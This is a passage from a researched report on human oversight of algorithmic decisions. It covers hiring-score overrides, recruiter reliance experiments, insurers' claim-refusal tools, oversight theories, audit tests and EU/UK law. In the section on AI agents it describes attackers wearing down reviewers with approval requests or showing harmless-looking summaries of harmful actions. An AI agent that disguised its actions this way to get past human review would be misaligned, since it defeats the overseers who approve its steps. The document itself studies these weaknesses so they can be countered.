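*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whoever they preferred. The firms mainly wanted people who would stay, because the typical worker spent the first few weeks in paid training and left after 99 days.

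The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer.

The researchers then looked at 445 managers who had the test. For each person a manager hired, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went without a job. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

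Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those who overrode the test more often hired people who left sooner. An override rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter job tenure. Those hires weren't more productive either, at least in the six firms that supplied figures on output. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many of the overrides came from bias or mistakes.

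This was not an experiment. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored them. But the result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where declined offers are less likely to explain it.

Hiring also has the selective labels problem described in the section on courts, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by following applicants whom managers passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow one did, but that difference could be due to chance.

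The jobs were simple, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. A manager's judgment may be more useful in skilled work.

### Letting the AI ask the questions

An AI can also collect the information and leave the judgment to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standard test. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. The last two figures are almost the same, so the extra recruits were apparently about as likely as the others to stay a month. When applicants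 had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

The AI's interviews drew out more information relevant to the job, which may explain the extra offers. This fits the finding in the third section that people and AI perform better together when they do different parts of a task.

### Does a better AI make recruiters careless?

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a firm may get better decisions from a less accurate AI because its staff will pay more attention. In the paper's model, a recruiter can follow the AI or make the effort to assess the candidate independently. The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right, which greatly favours checking. If the effort is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a right decision by at least 10 percentage points, the recruiter makes it unless the AI's advice leaves them more than 90% sure. A more accurate AI leaves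 the recruiter that sure more often, so they check less.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each and choose whom to interview for a job that required mathematics. The CVs described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The figures below cover the 32 CVs each recruiter reviewed after practising and are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

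| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Time per CV | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each CV than those with the 75% AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference arose because the weaker AI slowed people down. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two AI groups. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a second measure that also gave credit for confidence in right answers, and that result was borderline.

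The table is better evidence of under-reliance than of carelessness. If recruiters with the 85% AI had followed all its advice, they would have been right 85% of the time, 11 points more than they managed. Even those with a perfect AI, who knew it was almost never wrong, rejected 15% of its recommendations. A firm that cared only about accuracy would therefore have done best to buy the better AI and let it decide. Buying a worse one to keep staff alert makes sense only if their attention adds more accuracy than the worse advice takes away, and in this experiment it did not.

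### When the advice discriminates

Human reviewers are supposed to stop an AI from discriminating, but they may not, even when they can see it happening. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

In the study, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Two kinds of AI were trained on the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind used neither. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these participants as applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, with one kind of AI or with none. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

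The screen showed the plus or minus that the generic AI gave each applicant for gender and nationality, and the instructions warned that relying on this AI might lead to discrimination. The conference paper on the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the professionals were still as likely to follow it as the fair AI. Even when an AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time.

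Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences had about as much influence with either AI as without one, so the AI's bias was added to theirs.

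The generic AI was also more accurate, at about 92% compared with 85% for the fair one, although both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. A bank or employer that chose between the two systems on accuracy alone would pick the one that discriminates.

Employees might not object to a bias that helps them meet their firm's targets. In interviews and group sessions after the experiment, participants said their role was to represent their employer's point of view, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Gaudeul and colleagues summarise this as putting the company's interests before fairness. Only 13 volunteers took part, so it's unclear how common the attitude is, but it would be risky for a firm to rely on employees to correct such a bias.

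### Refusing claims in about a second

Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the treatment on a claim matched the diagnosis. In 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

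Nobody can assess a medical file in that time, and according to ProPublica the doctors didn't open the files. They were formally in the loop, but by the EDPS standard in the first section, the process was in effect automated.

Cigna has said that the technology verifies the codes on claims and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. In its reply to a lawsuit in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, a fixed rule that matches codes leaves a doctor as much to check as a machine-learning model does, because a patient may have good reasons for a treatment that the codes don't show.

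The case against Cigna has narrowed since it began in 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal court found that PxDx had not reviewed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. The court dismissed the legal claims for unpaid benefits but allowed others, for breach of duty to members and unfair competition, to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary.

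By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent other members. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

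### Predicting when care should end

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients with Medicare Advantage plans would need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. Private insurers run these plans for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that it used the tool to override doctors and end care too early, and that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed.

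UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan for the care a patient may need, and that medical directors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria. But the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is a margin of about five hours for a 20-day stay. Under a target like this, the prediction would in effect determine how long a patient stayed, even if the tool was officially meant only for planning.

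In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims and let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. As in the Cigna case, the insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions. Neither ruling settled whether the insurer had broken its promise.

In January 2026, traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, began a pilot called WISeR. In six states, technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, including some nerve stimulators and knee operations. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews avoid, adjusted for measures of quality. Refusing useless operations saves public money, but a company may also gain from refusing useful ones unless those mistakes show up in the quality measures.

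### Who pays for a mistake

An insurer's gain from a wrongful refusal depends on how many people appeal. If a share *a* of wrongly refused members appeal and a share *r* of them win, the insurer keeps

1 − *ar*

of the money it should have paid, before the cost of handling appeals. ProPublica reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of those refusals were overturned. At these rates, the insurer would keep 84%. In the federal data described by PBS News Hour, customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals in 2021, which would let insurers keep at least 99.8%.

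These examples illustrate the incentive, not how often insurers are wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80% probably overstates the error rate among all refusals. Insurers also have reasons to avoid mistakes, such as the risk of lawsuits and of losing members. Where an employer pays for its staff's care and the insurer only handles the claims, most of the immediate saving from a refusal goes to the employer.

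Lenders and employers have less to gain from wrongly turning someone away, because they lose a customer or a good worker, but the applicant may lose far more. If a bank earns £500 on a loan that is repaid and loses £5,000 on one that isn't, it makes money on average only when the chance of default is below 500/5,500, or about 9%. The bank will therefore refuse people with a 10% risk, although nine out of ten of them would repay. This can happen even when the score is perfectly accurate and the loan officer uses it as the bank intends.

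Better prediction can help applicants too, by identifying safe borrowers whom older methods would refuse. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results from the lender Upstart, whose model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. Upstart supplied the figures, and they compare two models rather than a model with a loan officer.

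A randomised comparison of software and human staff in car lending gives a more mixed picture. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans decided by software earned 10.2% more profit. Borrowers defaulted less often, but part of the extra profit came from higher interest rates. What the lender measures as an improvement can therefore include a cost to its customers. (How far a lender may lean on a score is also a legal question, which the EU's top court addressed in its SCHUFA ruling.)

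Firms learn how borrowers and workers turn out only if they accept them, a problem known as selective labels, so they find out about the bad ones they accepted but not the good ones they rejected. A model retrained on a firm's own records can therefore keep rejecting people like those the firm wrongly rejected before. A lender can find out whom it is wrongly refusing by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accepting some losses. An insurer can check its refusals without that risk by having independent doctors read the full files for a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. It can then pay the claims it wrongly refused.

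## When does human oversight make a real difference?

Human oversight makes a real difference when it prevents more harm than it causes. A reviewer who corrects ten wrong refusals but overturns thirty sound decisions has made matters worse. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the system rarer and less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each harder than the last. A person can take over when the system breaks down, find and correct its wrong outputs, or tell right outputs from wrong ones reliably enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Institutions that promise a human check usually mean that staff will find wrong outputs, which people do very unevenly.

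### What the person needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and have intentions that fit the role.

It is hard to see how oversight could work if the overseer has no power to affect what happens. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that give no such power, such as a stop button that doesn't work. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A reviewer of university applications may have enough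 power if they can disregard the software's ranking and report problems to the provider. Even an observer who only makes developers more careful affects outcomes indirectly.

Knowledge means recognising that something is wrong and knowing what would put it right. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Pilots had too little information and training about it, and in two fatal crashes they hesitated or struggled to override it. The person doesn't need to understand the algorithm, though. Allegheny's call workers caught wrong scores because they knew about the families. According to Gaube and colleagues, meeting this condition requires that the information reach the person, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. Someone with no relevant knowledge who rejects recommendations at random will occasionally stop a bad one, but will overturn good ones at the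 same rate.

A person also has to be able to choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom can prevent. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, and the fault would lie with whoever designed it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two sets of 41 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

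Effective oversight requires fitting intentions as well as power, knowledge and self-control. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the other three and use them to mark down applicants of colour. More often, the overseer has two duties that conflict. An HR manager, for example, may have to keep a hiring tool fair while inviting only the candidates who look strongest. The bank and personnel staff in the Joint Research Centre study put their employer's interests first.

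This is the hardest of the four to defend as a strict requirement. A reviewer who cares only about money may catch many errors if the employer pays for each one found, although that works only for errors the employer wants found. The word "fitting" also leaves open who defines the role. An insurer may see the job as controlling costs, while a patient would expect the reviewer to protect patients.

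Sterz and colleagues hold that the four conditions are not only necessary but enough, though they are enough partly by definition. The overseer needs "sufficient" power and knowledge, and the paper leaves such words vague on purpose because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different things. If a radiologist with plenty of time, full authority and good intentions overrules a correct AI, a defender of the theory can reply that the radiologist lacked sufficient knowledge. That may be right, but nobody could have learned it by inspecting the hospital's procedures. The conditions are therefore more useful for working out why oversight failed than for certifying in advance that it will succeed.

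On one account of moral responsibility, anyone who has the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm is morally responsible for preventing it. An institution that withholds the time or information its reviewers need can't fairly hold them responsible for the errors they miss.

### Control over the whole arrangement

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with weapons and considers the whole system of software, people and rules, not just the individual reviewer. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

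Tracking means that the arrangement responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts were different in a way that mattered, the result would be different too. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition because it had learned to look for snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Robodebt's income averaging also failed because it didn't account for when people had earned their money. An officer who approved every notice based on the average would have added no control.

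Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that can open when programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap exists in an office where the system's provider knows its error rates but the caseworker who signs the decision does not.

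The two accounts can lead to different judgements about the same system. Sterz and colleagues require a person who can intervene. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, under the tracking condition, control depends mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and less on a direct causal link between them. A system could therefore be under meaningful control without anyone approving each case, and having someone approve each case would not guarantee such control.

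Tracking also has a weakness, because people can disagree about whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. Software that faithfully carried out the Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits could also pass the tracking test.

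### Green's argument

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks governments rely on oversight far too readily. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on condition that a person stays involved. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and some demand that the oversight be meaningful.
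2. These conditions protect the public only if people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence shows that people mostly can't. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably solves the problem.
4. The requirement therefore offers little protection, but it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the vendor point to the human when something goes wrong.

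The third step is well supported as a claim about averages, since people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone in the meta-analyses described earlier. But there are exceptions. People identifying birds corrected many of the AI's mistakes, a tenth of the mid-Atlantic bail judges improved on the risk score, and Green concedes that Allegheny's staff overrode many wrong scores. Sterz and colleagues cite the Allegheny study as a reason not to dismiss oversight altogether. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, adds that researchers still dispute the evidence on people's biases towards algorithms.

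These replies show that people can correct an algorithm, particularly when they have information it lacks, but not that a rule requiring oversight will put people in that position. Green also notes in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, a more mundane obstacle that no rule removes by itself.

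The fourth step is a political claim, and the evidence for it is thinner. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop, as Green's argument predicts. UnitedHealth also answered criticism of nH Predict by pointing to the medical directors who make its decisions. But this doesn't prove that institutions would give up flawed tools if nobody could offer human oversight as reassurance. Some might automate the decision completely, as Australia largely did with Robodebt.

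Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm should be part of the decision, and show with experiments that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this rule, before its model flagged any real claimants, DWP would have had to show that caseworkers can tell which flagged requests are honest and which are fraudulent.

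Laux supports this kind of testing but sees a limit when the goal is fairness. An agency can test whether oversight reduces deaths and injuries, because everyone agrees that fewer are better. But people disagree about what makes a set of decisions fair, so a test based on one definition may create an illusion of certainty. A test before launch also can't show how staff will behave after a year of routine use, so an agency would have to repeat it.

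### Planning for reviewers who fail

Laux proposes institutionalised distrust, which assumes that reviewers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by organising distrust. They have elections, courts and separate branches of government because officials may fail or abuse their power. Laux draws six principles for AI oversight from this, each with a possible drawback.

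| Principle | What it could mean in practice | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Institutions test whether their reviewers are competent | False certainty about what counts as fair |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so none depends on one client | Lost experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide | Groups can amplify errors |
| Limited powers | Oversight bodies check one another | Power may move to a less competent body |
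| Accountability | People can appeal or sue | Little use to people who can't learn the reasons |
| Transparency | Institutions publish how well oversight works | Lay readers may not understand it |

Laux expects these principles to restrain bad incentives more reliably than they create competence. Collective decisions illustrate why. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong recommendations and either of them can stop a case. If their misses are unrelated, two reviewers together catch

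1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 84%.

If both reviewers miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 40% of errors, the pair catches 64%, hardly better than one attentive person at half the cost. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring case with two official overseers, each of whom could leave the responsibility to the other.

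Nobody has yet tested the six principles together. Robodebt suggests that they depend on one another, since successful appeals achieved little as long as the department didn't have to justify its method.

### Watching a machine that does the job better

All these proposals face a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. An employer installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Automation also takes away the practice that keeps an operator skilled, so when the system fails, often on the hardest cases, the operator is out of practice at working by hand.

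People are least able to check a more accurate system when they work from the same information it does. A mediocre chess player can't usefully check the moves of a program that beats grandmasters. Reviewers can contribute more when they have information the system lacks. A caseworker who is less accurate than a risk score overall may still know that a claimant has just left hospital, much as the observer in Meehl's example knew that a man predicted to go to the cinema had broken his leg. Institutions can therefore reduce the problem by choosing reviewers who know things the system doesn't. But this advantage shrinks as institutions give their systems more of the case file and as staff stop gathering facts for themselves.

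### Agents and approval fatigue

AI agents make oversight harder because they take many steps and keep asking for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It describes a user who has to get a task done, follow the agent's plan, judge whether each action is safe and foresee its consequences, all from long records that the agent produces faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, the user develops approval fatigue and stops looking closely at what they approve.

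*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Approval fatigue could also affect the systems themselves, because developers often train models on users' reactions and treat approval as a sign of success. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified plans. This effect is plausible but has not been measured. Their broader claim that oversight erodes skill rests partly on users' own reports and on studies of other kinds of automation.

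Interviews suggest that even experienced users don't check everything an AI system does in everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports how 17 software developers supervised coding agents. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although such tests cover only the problems someone thought to test for. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ. But these were heavy users checking work in their own field, and a caseworker supervising an agent would probably find it harder.

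The developers also did some oversight in advance by limiting what the agent could do and planning the task with it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar, with approval reserved for actions that need human judgment. In the earlier example of a lender's agent, one person reviewed about 300 proposals in an eight-hour day. Suppose 270 are payment reminders and 30 would freeze a customer's account. If the reminders go out within fixed limits and only the freezes need approval, the reviewer has 16 minutes for each decision instead of about a minute and a half. The lender then has to check the reminders another way, such as by reading a sample.

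People may not adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts. Practice may well teach users where an agent tends to fail, but it won't give them more time to read what the agent did.

### Twenty seconds for each target

Military targeting is the hardest case for human review, because the decisions can kill people and commanders want the software for its speed. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew from a check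 of several hundred names that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

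If the officers' account is right, reviewers could reject a target but had almost no relevant knowledge. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. An error rate of 10% would mean some 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking the target's sex could catch only the errors involving women. If the IDF's account is right, analysts had independent evidence and time to examine it.

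A person approves each target in both accounts, so we can't use that approval to tell which account is true. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human to make a decision shortly before every attack. The officers described such a decision, and it would have protected hardly anyone. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls an operator "in the kill chain" too loose a requirement for this reason. The operator has limited information and little time, and getting a full picture would take up the time the AI is meant to save.

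Records of how long analysts spent on each target, what evidence they opened and how many targets they refused would help show which account is closer to the truth. The IDF's statement gave none of this information. Such records matter more in war than in a welfare office, because outsiders often can't establish afterwards whether someone who was killed was a militant. An army attacking this many targets has to employ far more analysts or attack fewer targets if it wants real review.

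### Tests an outsider could apply

Auditors, courts and journalists often have only the override rate, but they cannot judge the quality of oversight from that figure alone. For example, staff in three offices could each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 20 of them, yet the quality of their oversight could differ.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 | 200 |
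| Wrong ones that staff corrected | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Right ones that staff overturned | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 40 | 180 |

Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 2%. Staff in Office A removed most of the errors, those in Office B doubled the number of errors, and those in Office C never made a bad override but left nine-tenths of the errors in place. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. It could also mean, as in Poland, that staff are adjusting the answers they enter instead of the result. A high rate doesn't show that oversight is working either, since the hiring managers who most often overrode their test made worse hires.

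The override rate becomes informative once an outsider has an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If staff override a share *o* of recommendations and a share *e* are wrong, they can have corrected at most

*o* / *e*

of the errors. In Office C that is 2% divided by 20%, or a tenth. This is only an upper limit, because some of the overrides may themselves be mistakes.

Time per case is the easiest thing to check, often without access to the software. If four reviewers working seven hours a day handle 2,000 recommendations a day, they have about 50 seconds for each. An auditor can compare that with the time needed to read a typical file. Too little time is strong evidence that the review isn't real, as it was at Cigna, while enough time shows only that a review was possible. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest looking for patterns, such as review times that fall while approval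 rates stay the same, or that don't rise for complicated cases.

An auditor can test attention more directly by planting known mistakes among real recommendations and counting how many the staff catch. The mistakes have to resemble the system's own, since the workers in the emissions experiment caught most swapped digits but less than a third of the errors that required understanding. The auditor also has to count how many correct recommendations staff reject, or overly suspicious reviewers will look better than they are. A small test is weak evidence, since staff who catch all of 30 planted errors could still plausibly be missing up to about 10% of such errors in general. The auditor must also be able to stop each case before the decision takes effect, so that no planted error reaches a real claimant.

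Mitchell and colleagues propose giving staff a break, a change of task or retraining when they miss planted errors. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into a performance score. Staff might then learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

An outsider can also check whether human review improves decisions. Independent experts can take a sample of overrides and judge whether the system's recommendation or the final decision was better, without knowing which is which. They should also check a sample of recommendations that staff accepted, because overrides don't show the errors that staff missed. Where outcomes are available, as in medicine, they are better evidence than expert opinion. If the system makes many mistakes and reviewers rarely improve its decisions, oversight makes little difference, even if staff have enough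 time and pass the planted-error test.

The remaining test is how the institution treats staff who override the system. An outsider can check whether overriding takes more paperwork than agreeing, and whether overrides count against a productivity target. If only overrides need a written justification, as in Poland, the institution could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those in which staff agreed with the system. The most informative records concern decisions that turned out badly. If managers questioned an employee who was wrong to override the system, but not one who made an equally serious mistake by following it, other staff will have learned that following the system is safer.

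## What does the law require of human decision-makers?

Most of the law on AI-assisted decisions governs how a person takes part and what they need to know, and little of it requires the decisions to be better. Some rules, such as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), apply only when no person has played a real part. Others, such as parts of the EU's AI Act, also cover systems that only advise.

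### When does human involvement keep a decision from counting as automated?

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

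The argument is usually about the word "solely". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats an example from the EU's guidelines in which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account.

A score can count as an automated decision even when another company makes the final choice. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, nobody could have given her a full explanation, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision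 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases.

This test depends on what happens after a low score, so no one has to prove whether bank staff read the files. But, like an override rate, it can't distinguish careless review from careful review of an accurate score. The ruling also sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and its application is less clear when one institution both calculates the score and makes the decision.

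The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may use software to select risky cases without a specific law authorising it, provided that they first investigate the risk of discrimination and that people meaningfully review the selected cases. The consultation draft of its guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives the example of a warehouse worker flagged by an algorithm for clocking in late after a dentist appointment. If the reviewer cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated.

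The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the guidance covers workload, training, real authority to override and the monitoring of override rates. The guidance sets no minimum time per case.

In August 2025 the authority asked the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst), whose risk model featured in the childcare benefits affair, for a plan to check its selection tools against Article 22 (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)). According to the tax office's response, one of the authority's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax office had not yet been able to show that it did. An institution therefore needs evidence that it carries out reviews,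 as well as a policy requiring them.

The UK has replaced Article 22 with four new articles. *Rights of the data subject*, the official text, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

| Article | What it does |
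|---|---|
| 22A | Defines solely automated and significant decisions |
| 22B | Restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, or rely on one particular legal basis |
| 22C | Requires institutions to inform people about automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result |
| 22D | Lets the government define meaningful involvement further, with Parliament's approval |

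The EU prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK now allows most of them if safeguards are in place. Huq (2026) notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that those safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. They do not cover a decision in which a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced it. An institution can therefore remove the applicant's right under Article 22C to contest the decision by adding a reviewer, so it matters a great deal how much involvement counts as meaningful.

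Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets a fairly high standard for meaningful human involvement in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. The reviewer should understand the system's limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. The standard applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. On this reading, a recruiter who reviews an AI's shortlist is meaningfully involved in choosing among the people on it, but not in rejecting applicants whose files nobody opened.

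Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement either. A Polish job-centre adviser who typed in a person's answers and accepted the resulting profile would probably not have been meaningfully involved. The guidance may be less useful against harmful fixed rules, because when a system automatically applies a simple rule that people have set, the ICO does not treat the result as the system's decision. A department could try to describe something like Robodebt's income averaging as such a rule, although the ICO lists benefits, taxes and penalties among the areas where decisions are significant.

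### What must the overseer be able to do?

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
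- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

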